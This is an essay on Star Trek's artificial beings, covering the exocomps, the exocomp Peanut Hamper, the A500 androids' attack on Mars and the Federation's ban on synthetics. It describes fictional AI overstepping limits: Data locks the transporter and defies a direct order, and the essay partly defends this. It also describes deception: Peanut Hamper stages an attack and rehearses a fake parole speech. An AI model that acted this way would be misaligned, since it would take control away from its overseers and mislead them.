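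Data locks the transporter controls when the exocomps are already on the pad. Riker gives him a direct order to release the lock, and Data refuses, even if it means a court martial. He argues that nothing justifies sacrificing one life form for another, then volunteers to go himself. Riker won't allow it, because the radiation would destroy Data's brain. Data answers that he may sacrifice himself because he can choose to, while the exocomps have no such choice. This gives Riker the idea of asking the exocomps.

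The crew reconnects the exocomps' command pathways so that they can shut down if they object, and Data enters the instructions for the mission. The exocomps stay on, replace Data's instructions with their own, make new tools and change the transporter coordinates from a point near the stream to the station's core. Data credits them with "superior experience" of such work, which he distinguishes from superior intelligence. Riker allows the changes.

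On the station, the exocomps, with some help from Picard and La Forge, distort the particle stream until the *Enterprise* can beam the two officers out. Two exocomps also return. The third stays behind to maintain the distortion while the others leave, and the crew can't recover it.

The official synopsis, reprinted in TrekCore's *The Quality of Life*, puts the word "choose" in quotation marks. This seems reasonable, because an exocomp that doesn't shut down may have agreed to a mission or may simply be working normally. The reviewer at Doux Reviews thinks that, once asked, the exocomps follow orders and go. But they changed the orders Data had entered, keeping his goal and replacing a plan that would have destroyed all three of them. That is much better evidence of a choice than their failure to shut down.

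The exocomp that stays behind is harder to interpret. Data's case started with an exocomp that protected itself, but this one sacrifices itself. The reviewer in TrekToday's *Retro Review* asks whether the sacrifice shows altruism or the kind of disregard for individuals found among the Borg, a hostile collective of part-machine beings. The exocomps can evidently weigh a danger against a task, but nobody learns whether the lost one minded, so their behaviour doesn't exclude the second reading.

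### Alive, sentient or able to refuse

DeCandido gives the episode a low rating, mainly because he thinks Data is wrong to ask whether the exocomps are alive rather than whether they are sentient. By Data's own account a virus is alive too, and Data presumably won't lock the sickbay computers to stop Crusher from treating a patient for one. Sentience was the issue at Data's hearing, and DeCandido sees nothing in the episode that proves the exocomps have it.

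His objection works well against Data's claim that one life form may never die for another. The main review at Jammer's Reviews adds that people value some lives more than others because of their attachments. For example, a driver who hits a deer feels less than one who hits a stranger. TrekToday's reviewer asks how Data could then justify firing on Romulan ships, and thinks it absurd to let two people die for machines that Farallon could probably rebuild.

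Data's partial answer about rebuilding is that a new exocomp would lack the pathways the old one had formed through its work, and those pathways are the reason anyone thinks it might be more than a tool. A commenter at Jammer's Reviews suggests that these may be the only exocomps in existence, in which case Riker's plan would destroy the whole kind.

Data's argument about choice is stronger than his argument about life. If he had cared only about the exocomps' survival, asking them would have solved nothing, because they might have agreed and died. He had been willing to die in their place, but he accepts Riker's compromise of asking them. His remaining objection is that Riker meant to remove their ability to refuse and then send them to their deaths.

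This doesn't entirely answer DeCandido's objection, since nobody needs a virus's consent. Consent matters only if the exocomps can give or withhold it. Data has some evidence that they can, because one of them refused an order. That evidence falls well short of meeting Maddox's three-part definition of sentience at the hearing, particularly on consciousness, but it is directly relevant to what Riker was about to do.

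Data also took an enormous risk. The main review at Jammer's Reviews criticizes him for being willing to lose the captain and the chief engineer on a hunch about machines that might have only a rudimentary intelligence. DeCandido thinks he should have been removed from his post on the *Enterprise* for the disobedience alone.

Picard's standard only partly supports Data's position. A slight possibility that the exocomps are alive is a good reason to spend a day testing them, but a much weaker reason to let two people die. Picard had not said how the crew should treat the exocomps while the question was unresolved. Data went beyond the duty to investigate and added a duty to protect them in the meantime. Such a duty makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible, but letting Picard and La Forge die would have been irreversible too.

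Afterwards, Picard tells Data that it was the most human decision he has ever made. Picard was one of the two men at risk, so he could forgive Data for the risk to himself, but he couldn't forgive him on La Forge's behalf. A commenter at Jammer's Reviews regrets that the episode never shows how La Forge felt. Riker never has to decide what to do if the exocomps refuse, because their own plan saves both officers.

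### What Farallon promised

Data tells Picard that he had an advocate when his own status was in question, but the exocomps had none. His advocacy saved them from Riker's first plan but won them very little for the future. Farallon says she doesn't know exactly what they are, and Memory Alpha quotes her as adding that "until I do, I won't be treating them as simple tools". She doesn't agree to free them or to ask them before their next job, and her promise would end if she decided that they were simple tools after all. Picard agrees to review the project in a couple of years, but that review concerns the mine.

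Accounts of the episode often misstate the promise. In DeCandido's review, Farallon promises not to treat the exocomps "as more than tools", which reverses her meaning and is presumably a slip. Memory Alpha's plot summary overstates the promise by having her decide to study them as intelligent beings. Theme Ontology's *The Quality of Life* lists as fact that Data discovered the exocomps had become sentient.

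An article in StarTrek.com's column *Below Deck with Lower Decks* goes further, reporting that later studies determined that exocomps were sentient artificial life forms, but it doesn't identify the studies or who accepted them. It also misdescribes the original episode, saying that three exocomps refused to enter danger when only one did. Snellgrove, in *Star Trek's Exocomps*, likewise reports that the Federation now considers them sentient, but cites no ruling. Both may be right about the general attitude a decade later, when an exocomp is in Starfleet.

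### Ensign Peanut Hamper

That exocomp appears in "No Small Parts", the 2020 finale of the first season of *Lower Decks*. She joins the starship *Cerritos* as an ensign, the most junior rank of officer, and Snellgrove calls her the first exocomp to receive a commission. The story is set in 2380, eleven years after Farallon's promise. She talks fluently and has named herself Peanut Hamper because she considers the name mathematically perfect. SlashFilm's *A Short History Of Exocomps In The Star Trek Universe* supposes that exocomps continued to evolve. That does not explain who made the new ones or whether anyone claimed to own them.

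Her shipmates accept her and her name. When the Pakleds, a hostile species, attack the *Cerritos*, she is the crew member best equipped to deliver a computer virus to the Pakled ship. She refuses, admits that she joined Starfleet to anger her father, and beams herself into space. Another starship rescues the *Cerritos* and leaves her drifting.

Peanut Hamper's refusal makes her a deserter, although in 2369 an exocomp's refusal to enter a dangerous place had been Data's first evidence that it was alive. The different treatment is fair. Farallon's exocomp had never agreed to anything, and it would certainly have been destroyed if it had gone back into the tunnel. Peanut Hamper had joined a service whose members accept some danger, and a captain is entitled to rely on that. When she enlisted, she made the choice about risking her life that Data had wanted exocomps to have.

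Peanut Hamper next appears in "A Mathematically Perfect Redemption", which DeCandido recaps in *The Not-So-Triumphant Return of Peanut Hamper* (2022). After months adrift, she crash-lands among a people who have given up advanced technology. She wins them over with medicine and useful gadgets and marries the leader's son. When scavengers attack the planet to steal its buried spaceships, she calls Starfleet for help and joins the defence. The captain of the *Cerritos* is willing to take her back, but the scavengers' captain reveals that Peanut Hamper had told them about the ships. She had staged the crisis so that she could look heroic and leave.

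The captain had been ready to overlook Peanut Hamper's desertion, so she was apparently locked up for the staged attack. She ends up at the Daystrom Institute, in a facility called Self-Aware Megalomaniacal Computer Storage, beside a power-hungry computer called AGIMUS. DeCandido's recap mentions no charge or trial between her exposure and her confinement. Data had expected a court martial for disobeying Riker. Peanut Hamper also held a commission and had done something much worse, but the institute stores her with its dangerous computers.

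Peanut Hamper is released in "A Few Badgeys More" (2023). D'Vana Tendi, the officer who first showed her around the *Cerritos*, travels to the institute for her parole hearing. According to DeCandido's review for Reactor, Peanut Hamper has rehearsed a fake speech of remorse and plans to conquer a planet with AGIMUS once both are free. While giving the speech, she realizes that she means every word. The board grants her parole, and she goes home to her family instead of carrying out the plan. The Spool's recap identifies her father as an exocomp named Kevin.

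The critic at The Escapist argues that the board had no reason to believe Peanut Hamper. Tendi remarks before the hearing that Peanut Hamper "hasn't been in there very long". The board reached the right result, but it relied on a speech Peanut Hamper had written to deceive it.

### Blame without a ruling

Parole only makes sense for someone who understands what she did and could behave differently in future. When an exocomp misbehaved, Farallon erased it and started again. The institute could presumably have done the same to Peanut Hamper, but it gives her work in a prison garden and asks whether she has changed. SlashFilm's article says the joke of her character is that exocomps aren't all heroes. The joke also implies a kind of equality, because the other characters think she is a bad officer but never treat her as defective.

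This supports only limited legal conclusions. *Lower Decks* is a comedy, and DeCandido complains that its parole hearing is a 21st-century practice out of place in the period. Still, the series is canon, and it shows Starfleet giving an exocomp an officer's duties and the Daystrom Institute holding her to account. No one says what she is or mentions a ruling that would protect her.

Peanut Hamper's commission alone would have given her little protection, as Data's gave him little before his hearing. If an engineer at the institute had wanted to take her apart to see how she worked, Peanut Hamper could have cited the ruling on Data, but it named only him. Her confinement would have made her position worse, since the institute already held her in a unit meant for computers.

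A ruling would also help separate Peanut Hamper's conduct from that of other exocomps. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting on DeCandido's 2022 recap, worried that her actions might undermine the acceptance of exocomps as a sentient and equal species, and that all of them could end up in the same computer jail or in exile. Nobody would propose imprisoning all humans because one ensign had conspired with scavengers. Bennett had particular reason to worry because the story had reached 2381, four years before the attack on Mars.

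## The attack on Mars and the decision to ban synthetics

On 5 April 2385, android labourers on Mars lowered the planet's defences, killed the people they worked with and helped to destroy Starfleet's main shipyard. The Federation responded by banning synthetic life. Starfleet officers had argued for Data, Lal and the exocomps before their cases were decided. No episode shows anyone doing the same for the androids on Mars, or for synthetics elsewhere who had no part in the attack.

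### The A500s at work

Scientists at the Daystrom Institute, including Bruce Maddox, built the A500 android only after Data's death in 2379. A500s worked at Utopia Planitia, the shipyard on and above Mars, and Memory Alpha describes them as strong enough to tear titanium with their bare hands. According to BreezeWiki's *A500*, they probably all had the same male face, and each had an identifying letter and number stencilled on its forehead. Between shifts they stood in storage in groups of twelve.

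In 2385 the yard was preparing a fleet to evacuate the Romulans, old rivals of the Federation, because their sun was about to explode. Picard, by then an admiral, led the rescue.

"Maps and Legends", the second episode of *Picard*, opens at one of the yard's stations on the morning of the attack. It is First Contact Day, the holiday that marks humanity's first meeting with an alien species, and only a skeleton crew is at work. The androids work through the holiday. A worker named Pincus opens their storage area and greets them with a big smile. The crew jokes with one of them, F8, who joins in without quite understanding the humour.

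Reviewers describe this scene differently. Women at Warp's recap describes the workers as having fun at F8's expense. Metawitches' recap describes most of them as tolerant and notes that they side with F8 against a colleague who isn't. Swapna Krishna, in StarTrek.com's *Recap*, thinks they treat the androids as workhorses. All three can be right, since the workers treat F8 more kindly than they would a piece of equipment, but nobody in the scene finds it odd that he lives in a cupboard.

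Krishna also calls the A500s "clearly non-sentient", and Memory Alpha similarly describes them as unable to interact with people on any meaningful level. The evidence in the episode is weaker than these descriptions suggest. F8's trouble with jokes proves little, because Data still could not grasp humour more than thirty years after his activation. Nobody on screen examines an A500 the way Data examined the exocomp.

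F8 gives the audience much less reason to suspect a mind than the exocomps did. Before the attack he never refuses an order, protects himself or says what he wants, and his later actions are no evidence either way because someone else is controlling him. The A500s were probably just machines that could talk, as their makers intended. Picard's old warning about a race of slaves applies to the Daystrom Institute unless it left out whatever made Data more than a machine, and no episode shows anyone checking whether it did.

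Una McCormack's *The Last Best Hope*, a licensed and therefore non-canon novel, states that the A500s were not sentient. According to BreezeWiki's summary, Maddox and a colleague, Estella Mackenzie, design them because Geordi La Forge needs labour to mass-produce transport ships for the Romulans. The design combines Maddox's cybernetics and Mackenzie's work on circuitry with biological components. The first A500s come online in late 2382, and scores of them are working on Mars by 2383. In this account, the A500s have a humane purpose and La Forge, one of Data's closest friends, is responsible for them, but the series confirms neither point.

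### The attack

The crew is complaining about lunch when F8 stops moving. His eyes light up, and he silently works through a wall of control panels. By the time the others notice, Mars's shields are down and the computer is announcing that "multiple synthetic units have been compromised". F8 shoots everyone who tries to stop him. The orbital defences fail, ships fire on the surface, and F8 then shoots himself in the head. Krishna supposes that F8's new programming included the suicide so that nobody could study his remains.

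The ships that attacked Mars probably belonged to Starfleet. Hillebrand and Schneider, in *Observations in PIC*, compare the footage in *Picard* with its first appearance in "Children of Mars", a short companion film from January 2020. The fighters had no Starfleet emblem in the short film, but the makers added one when they reused the shots. The emblem suggests that whoever hijacked the androids also used Starfleet's ships against the planet.

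The attack killed more than 92,000 people. The explosions ignited gases in the Martian atmosphere, and the fires were still burning more than a decade later. Memory Alpha's entry for 2385 puts the lost rescue fleet at 20,000 ships. Picard heard the news on the planet Vashti, where he was settling a quarter of a million Romulan refugees. Because of the attack, the Federation gave up the evacuation, and according to Gizmodo's *The Mars Attacks, 2385*, hundreds of millions died when the star exploded.

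### The official cause and the real one

The official conclusion was that the A500's operating system contained a fatal code error. Gizmodo describes the public account as a terrorist attack by rogue synthetic workers. Neither explanation easily justifies a ban on all synthetics. If the code was faulty, the natural remedy was to withdraw and repair only the A500. If the androids were terrorists, they had minds capable of a political aim, and Starfleet had been keeping such minds in storage between shifts. Both accounts left out the station computer's announcement, in the first minutes, that someone or something had compromised the units.

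Picard learns part of the truth in 2399 from Laris, who works at his vineyard and once served in the Tal Shiar, the Romulan secret police. She tells him about the Zhat Vash, a much older group hidden inside it, whose members loathe all artificial life. She says the group's influence is why Romulans build no androids, avoid cybernetics and limit their computers to numerical functions. She doesn't know what its members are afraid of.

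The eighth episode, "Broken Pieces", explains why Mars was attacked. The Zhat Vash keep the Admonition, an ancient warning about synthetic life, on Aia, a dead planet among eight suns that some unknown power moved into place. In a flashback to the year of the attack, Commodore Oh brings recruits there to experience the warning. According to Den of Geek's review, Oh is half Romulan and half Vulcan, and she infiltrated Starfleet not long after Soong began making androids. She arranged the attack on Mars so that the Federation would stop work on synthetics. By 2399 she is head of Starfleet Security.

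The writers apparently had Oh's secret in mind well before they revealed it. In the third episode, she wears sunglasses, although Vulcans have an inner eyelid that protects them from bright light. When a viewer raised this, Michael Chabon, the novelist who ran the series, asked what one might "logically infer". But Tamlyn Tomita, who played Oh, said the glasses were a tribute to the actress Anna Karina, an explanation Hillebrand and Schneider also quote.

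Oh's plan destroyed ships on Mars that were meant to evacuate Romulans, so the Zhat Vash must have valued an end to synthetic life above the survival of much of their own people. From inside Starfleet, Oh could help to hijack androids and perhaps steer an investigation, though no episode shows her steering one. Some years later, according to TV Tropes, Starfleet Security forced a captain to kill two synthetic visitors by threatening his ship and everyone aboard. But Oh had no authority to ban synthetics throughout the Federation, so she needed the government to react to the attack as she expected.

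The Romulan plot created the emergency, but the Federation could have believed the entire false finding and still limited its response to the A500. It therefore remains responsible for banning other synthetics, although some fans complain that the plot lets it off too easily by turning the ban into an enemy's trick.

### Three decisions after one attack

The attack prompted the Federation and Starfleet to end the Romulan rescue, cut back exploration and ban synthetics. These decisions had different reasons, though summaries tend to treat them as one. Viewers see much more of how Starfleet decided to end the rescue and cut back exploration than of how it reached the ban.

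The rescue was in political trouble before the attack. Admiral Kirsten Clancy, the head of Starfleet in 2399, tells Picard that fourteen species had threatened to leave the Federation unless it stopped helping the Romulans. Clancy places these threats before the attack, but some fan accounts place them after it, which makes them look like a reaction to the androids. When Picard objects that the Federation has no right to decide whether a species lives or dies, she gives a harsh but reasoned answer, that it does when thousands of other species depend on its unity.

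"The End Is the Beginning", the third episode, returns to 2385, after the attack, when Picard and his deputy, Raffi Musiker, have urged Starfleet Command to continue the evacuation. Picard has threatened to resign, which Syfy calls his final card, without expecting anyone to accept. Starfleet accepts, and later discharges Raffi. Picard complains that "nobody is thinking, nobody is listening. They're just reacting."

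The 2024 *Prodigy* episode "Ouroboros, Part II" shows the cut to exploration. According to Memory Alpha, Starfleet Command received a request to "scale back", stopped all exploratory missions and concentrated on protecting Federation citizens. Picard and Admiral Janeway, the former captain of the *Voyager*, opposed this. Fleet Admiral Jellico tells a meeting of officers that Starfleet has lost the A500s, that it is short of resources and engineers, and that its mission of peace will have to wait.

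Jellico's reasons are practical, and he could reverse the policy once Starfleet had built more ships and trained more engineers. They also show a cost of the ban, since the Federation itself dismantled the part of the android workforce that survived the attack. McCormack makes a similar connection in a discussion for Strange Horizons, where she treats a ban as the reason the relief mission collapsed. On that view, the three responses to the disaster were connected, because banning synthetics made it harder to replace the lost fleet, which made it easier to tell Picard that the rescue was impossible.

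Viewers learn that the Federation banned synthetics, but not how it reached the decision. Earl Green's episode guide, *The End Is The Beginning*, describes a Federation more interested in immediately banning synthetics than in saving Romulans, but the flashback doesn't identify who proposed the ban or voted for it. No episode shows a Federation Council debate, a hearing, or an official explaining why a fault in one model justified banning all synthetics. Clancy defends the end of the rescue to Picard, but not the ban.

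The flashback lasts only a few minutes, so a debate may have taken place offscreen. Picard had also just lost the argument and his career, so he may be unfair in describing people as merely reacting. Still, the ban contrasts sharply with the earlier cases, in which Data got a hearing, Lal was interviewed and the exocomps were tested in an experiment. The writers don't show anyone asking an artificial being to testify about the ban. Data was dead by 2385, but the holographic Doctor from *Voyager* had been through an arbitration about his own rights only a few years earlier.

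### Whether earlier disasters explain the ban

Some viewers find it hard to believe that one attack could turn the Federation against an entire class of beings. Others answer that Mars was only the last of several disasters. In 2381, in *Lower Decks*, three uncrewed Starfleet ships of the Texas class attack the people they serve and kill many of them, including the admiral who promoted the design. In 2384, in *Prodigy*, a weapon called the Living Construct spreads through Starfleet's communications, takes over its ships and makes them fire on one another. The attack on Mars follows a year later. These viewers argue that by then the public had seen machines turn on Starfleet three times in about four years and was ready to ban them.

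One fan compares the sequence to the 1990s bombings in the United States, which had frightened Americans before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another suggests that holographic doctors whom Starfleet had sent to work on waste barges may also have revolted. Nothing on screen confirms this, so it adds little to the case.

None of these earlier disasters had been written when Chabon and his colleagues wrote the ban. The Texas-class ships appeared only in 2022. That November, the recap *The Chase Is On as Star Trek Prodigy Returns* (2022) described the young heroes of *Prodigy* still keeping their ship away from Federation technology because of the weapon aboard. The disasters therefore can't show what the makers of *Picard* had in mind, but they can still count as causes inside the story, where 2381 comes before 2385. Fans who make the argument usually claim only this.

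The idea that a series of rogue machines led to the ban has weaknesses even within the story. Jellico talks about labour and resources and apparently doesn't mention those machines, though the episode's writers could have drawn on all these events. The Federation had also survived such disasters before without a ban, including the one Richard Daystrom's computer caused.

In *Prodigy*, an enemy turned Starfleet's ships against one another only a year before the attack on Mars, so sabotage should have been among the first explanations anyone considered. Investigators instead blamed a code error. The earlier attack makes the public's fear easier to believe, but it also makes the official finding less credible.

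The Federation can be defended more modestly, without citing earlier disasters, on the grounds that the death toll on Mars and the loss of the shipyard were reason enough to suspend research on androids until someone understood what had happened. One fan who accepts this still objects to going further and banning synthetic beings themselves. Fear after the attack can explain why the Federation wanted to do something drastic, but not why it should have banned androids who were nowhere near Mars.

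### What the makers said

Chabon gave his fullest answer on Instagram during the first season, after viewers complained that the new Federation was too dark. In replies reprinted by Gizmodo Australia, he asked what happens when forces hostile to the Federation's values test it, and when two of its principles, "security and liberty, say", conflict. He answered that "at first, it buckles", and that it may compromise or even betray its values. He thought that a Federation nothing could shake would be a magical land, and that the Federation's imperfection was part of what made it inspiring. He denied that he had created a "dark Federation".

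He was defending the series as a whole, but he had also co-written the episode in which Picard learns of the ban, and the description fits the ban well. "At first" is generous, though, because the ban lasts fourteen years.

Michael Chabon told the Los Angeles Times, in a joint interview with Patrick Stewart, that he wanted to examine claims earlier writers had made in passing, such as a future without money or war, and ask what they mean (*How novelist Michael Chabon lured Patrick Stewart back to the 'Star Trek' universe*, 2020). The ban raises the same question about the claim that the Federation welcomes new life.

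Stewart's interest was more directly political. He told Variety that the series was him "responding to the world of Brexit and Trump", a remark reprinted in Dark Horizons' *Stewart*. In Spokane Public Radio's *Patrick Stewart Didn't Want to Reprise Captain Picard in a Post-Brexit World* (2020), he said that the European Union had always made him feel that people were heading towards their own Federation, and that he was angry and embarrassed that Britain had decided to leave. He told Esquire Middle East that the audience should sense a "national failure" as well as a personal one.

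Nearly all of this concerns the Romulans. A union that turns inward and abandons refugees clearly parallels the politics Stewart had in mind, which explains why the rescue had to fail. It explains much less about why the Federation also had to outlaw synthetics. Chabon came closer to explaining the ban in an interview with the Jewish Journal, where he listed "the dangers posed by unchecked technology" among the fears that *Star Trek* has always reflected, but he was speaking about the franchise's history. The ban also serves the plot by forcing the makers of Data's successors into hiding and giving the Zhat Vash something to protect.

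The series also appeared on a subscription service. Baker and Pearson, in *Return and Renewal*, connect its tone to a wider move by such services towards grittier science fiction for adults. They quote a fan who considered the result a dystopia and "not Star Trek". Commercial fashion may therefore explain some of the darkness that Chabon defended on principle.

His principle about security and liberty applies to the ban only if somebody lost liberty. If the A500s had no inner life, as seems to be the case, the Federation took no freedom from them by dismantling them, and the main victims on Mars were the workers. The betrayal Chabon described must then be what the ban did to other synthetics, who could have wanted something for themselves.

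## What the ban prohibited and whom it reached

No episode of *Picard* shows the text of the ban. Viewers have to infer its terms, mostly from three conversations. One takes place outside Starfleet headquarters soon after the attack on Mars. The other two take place in 2399, when a journalist interviews Picard and when he visits the Daystrom Institute. The speakers are summarizing a law their listeners already know, and their summaries don't quite agree. In some versions the ban affected hardly anyone except the A500s, while in others it made every artificial being in the Federation illegal.

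### Piecing the law together

Picard gives the fullest summary of the ban in 2385, when he leaves headquarters and tells his deputy, Raffi, what Starfleet has decided. Women at Warp's *Picard Recap* divides it into three parts: an immediate ban on all synthetic lifeforms, an order to disassemble active units, and an end to all research. Memory Alpha lists nearly the same measures but says the Federation banned the *creation* of new synthetic beings. That wording restricts engineers, while a ban on synthetic lifeforms seems to apply to the androids themselves.

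The conversations in 2399 tend to support the wider version. In the dialogue that Metawitches quotes, the journalist mentions "a ban on synthetics", and Picard replies that the decision "to ban synthetic life-forms was a mistake". StarTrek.com's *Recap* of the same episode calls it a ban on artificial life. None of them quotes a statute, and people often describe laws more broadly than lawyers would.

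Picard and Raffi had planned a smaller evacuation of the Romulans, using reserve officers, ships taken out of storage and synthetic labour. Metawitches describes the androids as the advantage they held in reserve in case Starfleet complained about resources. Picard had once warned a court about a race of slaves, so he must have believed that these androids had no minds, or else had not asked whether they did. Starfleet rejected the plan. Gavia Baker-Whitelaw, recapping the episode for the Daily Dot, traces the refusal to a belief about what any android could do. The Federation was now concerned about androids in general, not only the A500.

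The research ban had softened by 2399, or had never been as complete as Picard made it sound. At the Daystrom Institute he meets Agnes Jurati, an expert on synthetic life, in the nearly empty laboratory of the Division of Advanced Synthetic Research. She tells him her division may do theoretical work but may not build anything. The institute has also just offered a young woman named Dahj Asha fellowships in artificial intelligence and quantum consciousness, which it could hardly do if the whole subject were illegal. Memory Alpha notes the contradiction without resolving it. Perhaps the Federation stopped all research at first and later allowed theoretical work again.

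Jurati adds that making any kind of synthetic would violate a "galactic treaty", though until then the ban has sounded like a Federation law. Memory Alpha suggests that she may mean the original ban or some later development. The word "galactic" can hardly be literal, since the Federation has explored only part of the galaxy. A treaty with several neighbouring powers is plausible, although no episode names any parties to it. Such a treaty could stop people from escaping the ban by working abroad, and the Federation might not be able to end it without the other parties.

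### Rights, creation and technology

A government afraid of androids could revoke the rights of those who already exist, forbid anyone to create more, or forbid the technology that makes them possible. These measures affect different people and need different justifications.

Before a government can revoke rights that a person already has, legal systems usually require safeguards such as notice, reasons that concern that individual and a chance to answer them. A fault in someone else's operating system would be a poor reason because it doesn't concern the person losing the rights.

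A ban on creating new persons restricts only their would-be makers. Many countries forbid human reproductive cloning, for example, but a child cloned illegally would have the same rights as other children, and the authorities would prosecute the scientist. Such a law can be reasonable even if its purpose is to protect the beings it prevents. Some fans defend the Federation's ban this way, arguing that people who can't tell when an android will become sentient shouldn't build androids and put them to work.

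Memory Alpha compares the ban on synthetics with an older prohibition on genetic engineering, which followed a series of wars on Earth. "Doctor Bashir, I Presume", a 1997 episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, shows how Starfleet treats a person who was altered in violation of that prohibition. Julian Bashir, a Starfleet doctor, is found to have been illegally enhanced as a child, when his parents took him outside the Federation for the procedure. The rules would end his career, and he keeps his commission only through a deal in which his father accepts a prison sentence. Still, the punishment falls on the parent who broke the law, and nobody proposes to undo the changes to Bashir's brain.

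A ban on a technology covers components and methods, whether or not they ever produce a mind. It is the easiest of these measures to adjust because a government can license some uses and forbid others. For example, hospitals use radioactive materials that most people may not own.

The ban on synthetics forbids the creation of beings who might be persons, and by ending research and construction, it effectively bans a technology. The order to disassemble active units is harder to classify. It disposes of dangerous equipment if a unit has no mind, but if the unit has one, it takes away every right the unit could have, including the right to go on living. Officials applying the order would need to know whether a unit had a mind, but the Federation had never settled on a test. Louvois had avoided the question at Data's hearing, and nobody had answered it since.

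### The androids that already existed

The A500s were the ban's obvious targets. Their supervisor on Mars called them "plastic people", and another worker said it wasn't as though they were people, according to TV Tropes. If they weren't people, dismantling them was comparable to recalling and destroying a defective product. Memory Alpha notes that many A500s worked at the Mars shipyard, which implies that others worked elsewhere and had nothing to do with the attack, but the Federation dismantled those too.

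In Trek Report's *PICARD* recap, Picard says only that the units have been shut down. Shutting down an android instead of taking it apart makes it easier to reverse the decision later. The Federation could have switched off the remaining A500s and kept them until it understood the attack, at little risk to the public. An untouched unit would also have helped investigators who wanted to know whether someone had tampered with the others. Viewers never see the dismantling or learn whether anyone examined the androids beforehand.

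Data had died in 2379, so the Federation never faced what would have been its most difficult case. If he had lived, the order to disassemble active androids would have applied to a serving Starfleet officer, and the only android with a legal ruling that he could refuse disassembly.

Louvois's ruling might not have saved Data. In most real legal systems, a legislature can override a court decision by passing a law, unless the decision rests on a constitution. Louvois mentioned no constitutional right, and a later law might have removed Data's freedom to choose without calling him property. Brownhill's doubts about Louvois's jurisdiction would also have helped the government. Data's best argument might have been that the ban covered androids built as equipment, like the A500s, and not a decorated officer whom Starfleet had admitted as a cadet.

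Data could not have counted on his reputation. Twenty years after his death, a journalist interviewing Picard about Mars asks whether Picard ever lost faith in Data. According to TV Tropes, Picard answers "never", but the question makes sense only if the attack has made some people suspicious of Data too.

B-4, the older android who resembles Data, lies in pieces in a drawer in Jurati's laboratory. He is the only android of Data's type shown in the Federation's possession after the ban. TV Tropes attributes his condition to the failure of Data's attempt to copy his own memories into him, rather than to the ban. Jurati tells Picard that most of those memories were lost and that B-4 was nothing like Data. This explains why he was of little use to her research, but not who decided to take him apart, when, or whether he agreed.

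At the end of *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), after Data's death, B-4 hums a song that Data had sung at a wedding. This may have been a fragment of copied memory or the beginning of something more, and an institute that cared about the difference would have waited before taking him apart. Rosen, in an essay for the medical humanities site Synapsis, compares the drawer that holds B-4's parts to an early modern cabinet of curiosities and argues that researchers in the series see artificial beings as "collections of parts". Even if B-4's disassembly had nothing to do with the ban, the ban probably made it permanent, because reassembling him would have meant producing an active android and Jurati's laboratory was not allowed to produce anything.

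### Holograms at work

Holograms still work openly in 2399, which is the largest gap in the ban as the series presents it. Starfleet evidently has no objection to using one at its archive in San Francisco, where Picard's belongings are stored. His guide there is Index, a hologram in the form of a woman. She tells him that in 2369 Data painted the picture he has come to see and called it *Daughter*.

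Picard then boards *La Sirena*, a private ship captained by Cristóbal Rios, a former Starfleet officer. Several holograms who look exactly like Rios help him run it. The medical hologram removes a piece of shrapnel from his shoulder, and the navigation hologram repairs the ship's sensors, teases Rios for being starstruck by Picard, and urges him to help a good man. Rios makes no effort to hide the holograms from Picard, a retired admiral. Rios is less useful than the archive as evidence about the law, because a man who takes illegal jobs might also keep illegal holograms.

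Memory Alpha counts some holograms as artificial lifeforms, but TV Tropes cites Index as a reason to doubt that the ban covers them all. The ban might exempt Index and Rios's crew if it applies only to sentient beings and they are no more than clever programs, but then the A500s should have been exempt too. F8, an A500, had trouble understanding a joke, while Rios's navigator can judge a stranger's character and tease his captain about him.

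The Federation might instead have feared strong bodies that an enemy could take over, which would explain the action against the A500s. But after an android lowered a planet's shields from inside a control room during an attack, a cautious government would also have worried about holograms, since a hologram that can hold a scalpel can also hold a weapon or operate a control panel.

Some fans infer that the ban covered only positronic technology or androids in human form. This reading fits what the series shows better than any other. It covers Data and B-4, probably covers the A500s, and leaves out holograms, whose minds run on ordinary computers. It also explains why Federation ships can keep their talking computers. But the characters use much broader terms. Picard speaks of synthetic life-forms, and Jurati of synthetics of any kind.

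The scope of the ban would have mattered to the holographic Doctor from *Voyager*. By 2385 he was a published author, and an arbitrator had upheld his rights in his own work. He could have continued his career if the law covered only positronic brains, but a ban on synthetic life would have included him as one of the Federation's most famous examples. The first season of *Picard* doesn't mention what became of him.

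The writers may not have considered the inconsistency between the treatment of holograms and androids. Jammer's Reviews calls the synth ban "undercooked as a philosophical dilemma" because it serves mainly as a plot device. Holograms were familiar and useful to the writers, while the plot depended on androids being forbidden. A line or two of dialogue about an exemption would have fixed the inconsistency, but it would also have drawn attention to how arbitrary the law was, if it let one artificial navigator work and required another to be disassembled because of what his brain was made of.

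### Exocomps and accidental minds

*Picard*'s account of the ban leaves out the exocomps as well. They are artificial, and Peanut Hamper had been a Starfleet ensign only a few years earlier. As far as we are told, they have no positronic brains, because Farallon developed them from ordinary industrial machines. The narrow reading of the ban would therefore exempt Peanut Hamper and her father, while the wide reading would count them as active units.

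In *Synthetic Diplomacy*, an article for the publisher of the licensed tabletop game *Star Trek Adventures*, Bennett asks why the Federation finds sentient androids so hard to make when sentient holograms and exocomps keep appearing. He also asks why nobody simply puts one of the sentient computers into a robot's head. He answers that each of these minds either arose by accident or came from outside the Federation. Federation scientists have seen artificial minds many times but still don't know how to make one on purpose.

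If Bennett is right, a ban on deliberate creation was badly suited to the problem. It stopped people like Jurati, whose laboratory had been close to building flesh-and-blood androids but, by her own account, was still far from making them sentient. It did nothing about a repair robot that became a person by learning as it worked, or a hologram that became one because its owner never switched it off. No episode explains what the law required when a permitted machine became a person. Its owner might have had to report it, but on the wide reading a report could have led to its disassembly.

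### Citizens or contraband

Bennett also asks what happened to artificial beings who were already part of the Federation, such as the Doctor and Peanut Hamper. He finds it hard to believe that the ban "would have stripped existing Federation citizens of their rights", and wonders whether it prohibited only research into making new artificial beings. He concedes that the question is unresolved in canon, which suits a game publisher because players can answer it for themselves.

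In Bennett's own adventure for the game, the planet Noaru, where androids are common, is negotiating to join the Federation when the ban takes effect. The players must rescue the talks while representing a law that some of them may dislike. To avoid contradicting *Picard*, Bennett made the Noaru's androids non-sentient, but their owners are as devoted to them as people are to pets. Although the story isn't canon, it shows that a law requiring the disassembly of androids could be cruel even where no android has a mind, because the Noaru would lose companions they loved.

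Rosen reads the ban as much harsher than Bennett does. In her summary, the attack led to a ban on the synthetics' "existence", and she connects personhood in the series with the right to exist. On this reading, the Federation did not have to revoke anyone's citizenship, because rights such as copyright in a novel would be of little use to synthetics once the law made their existence illegal and required officials to dismantle them on sight.

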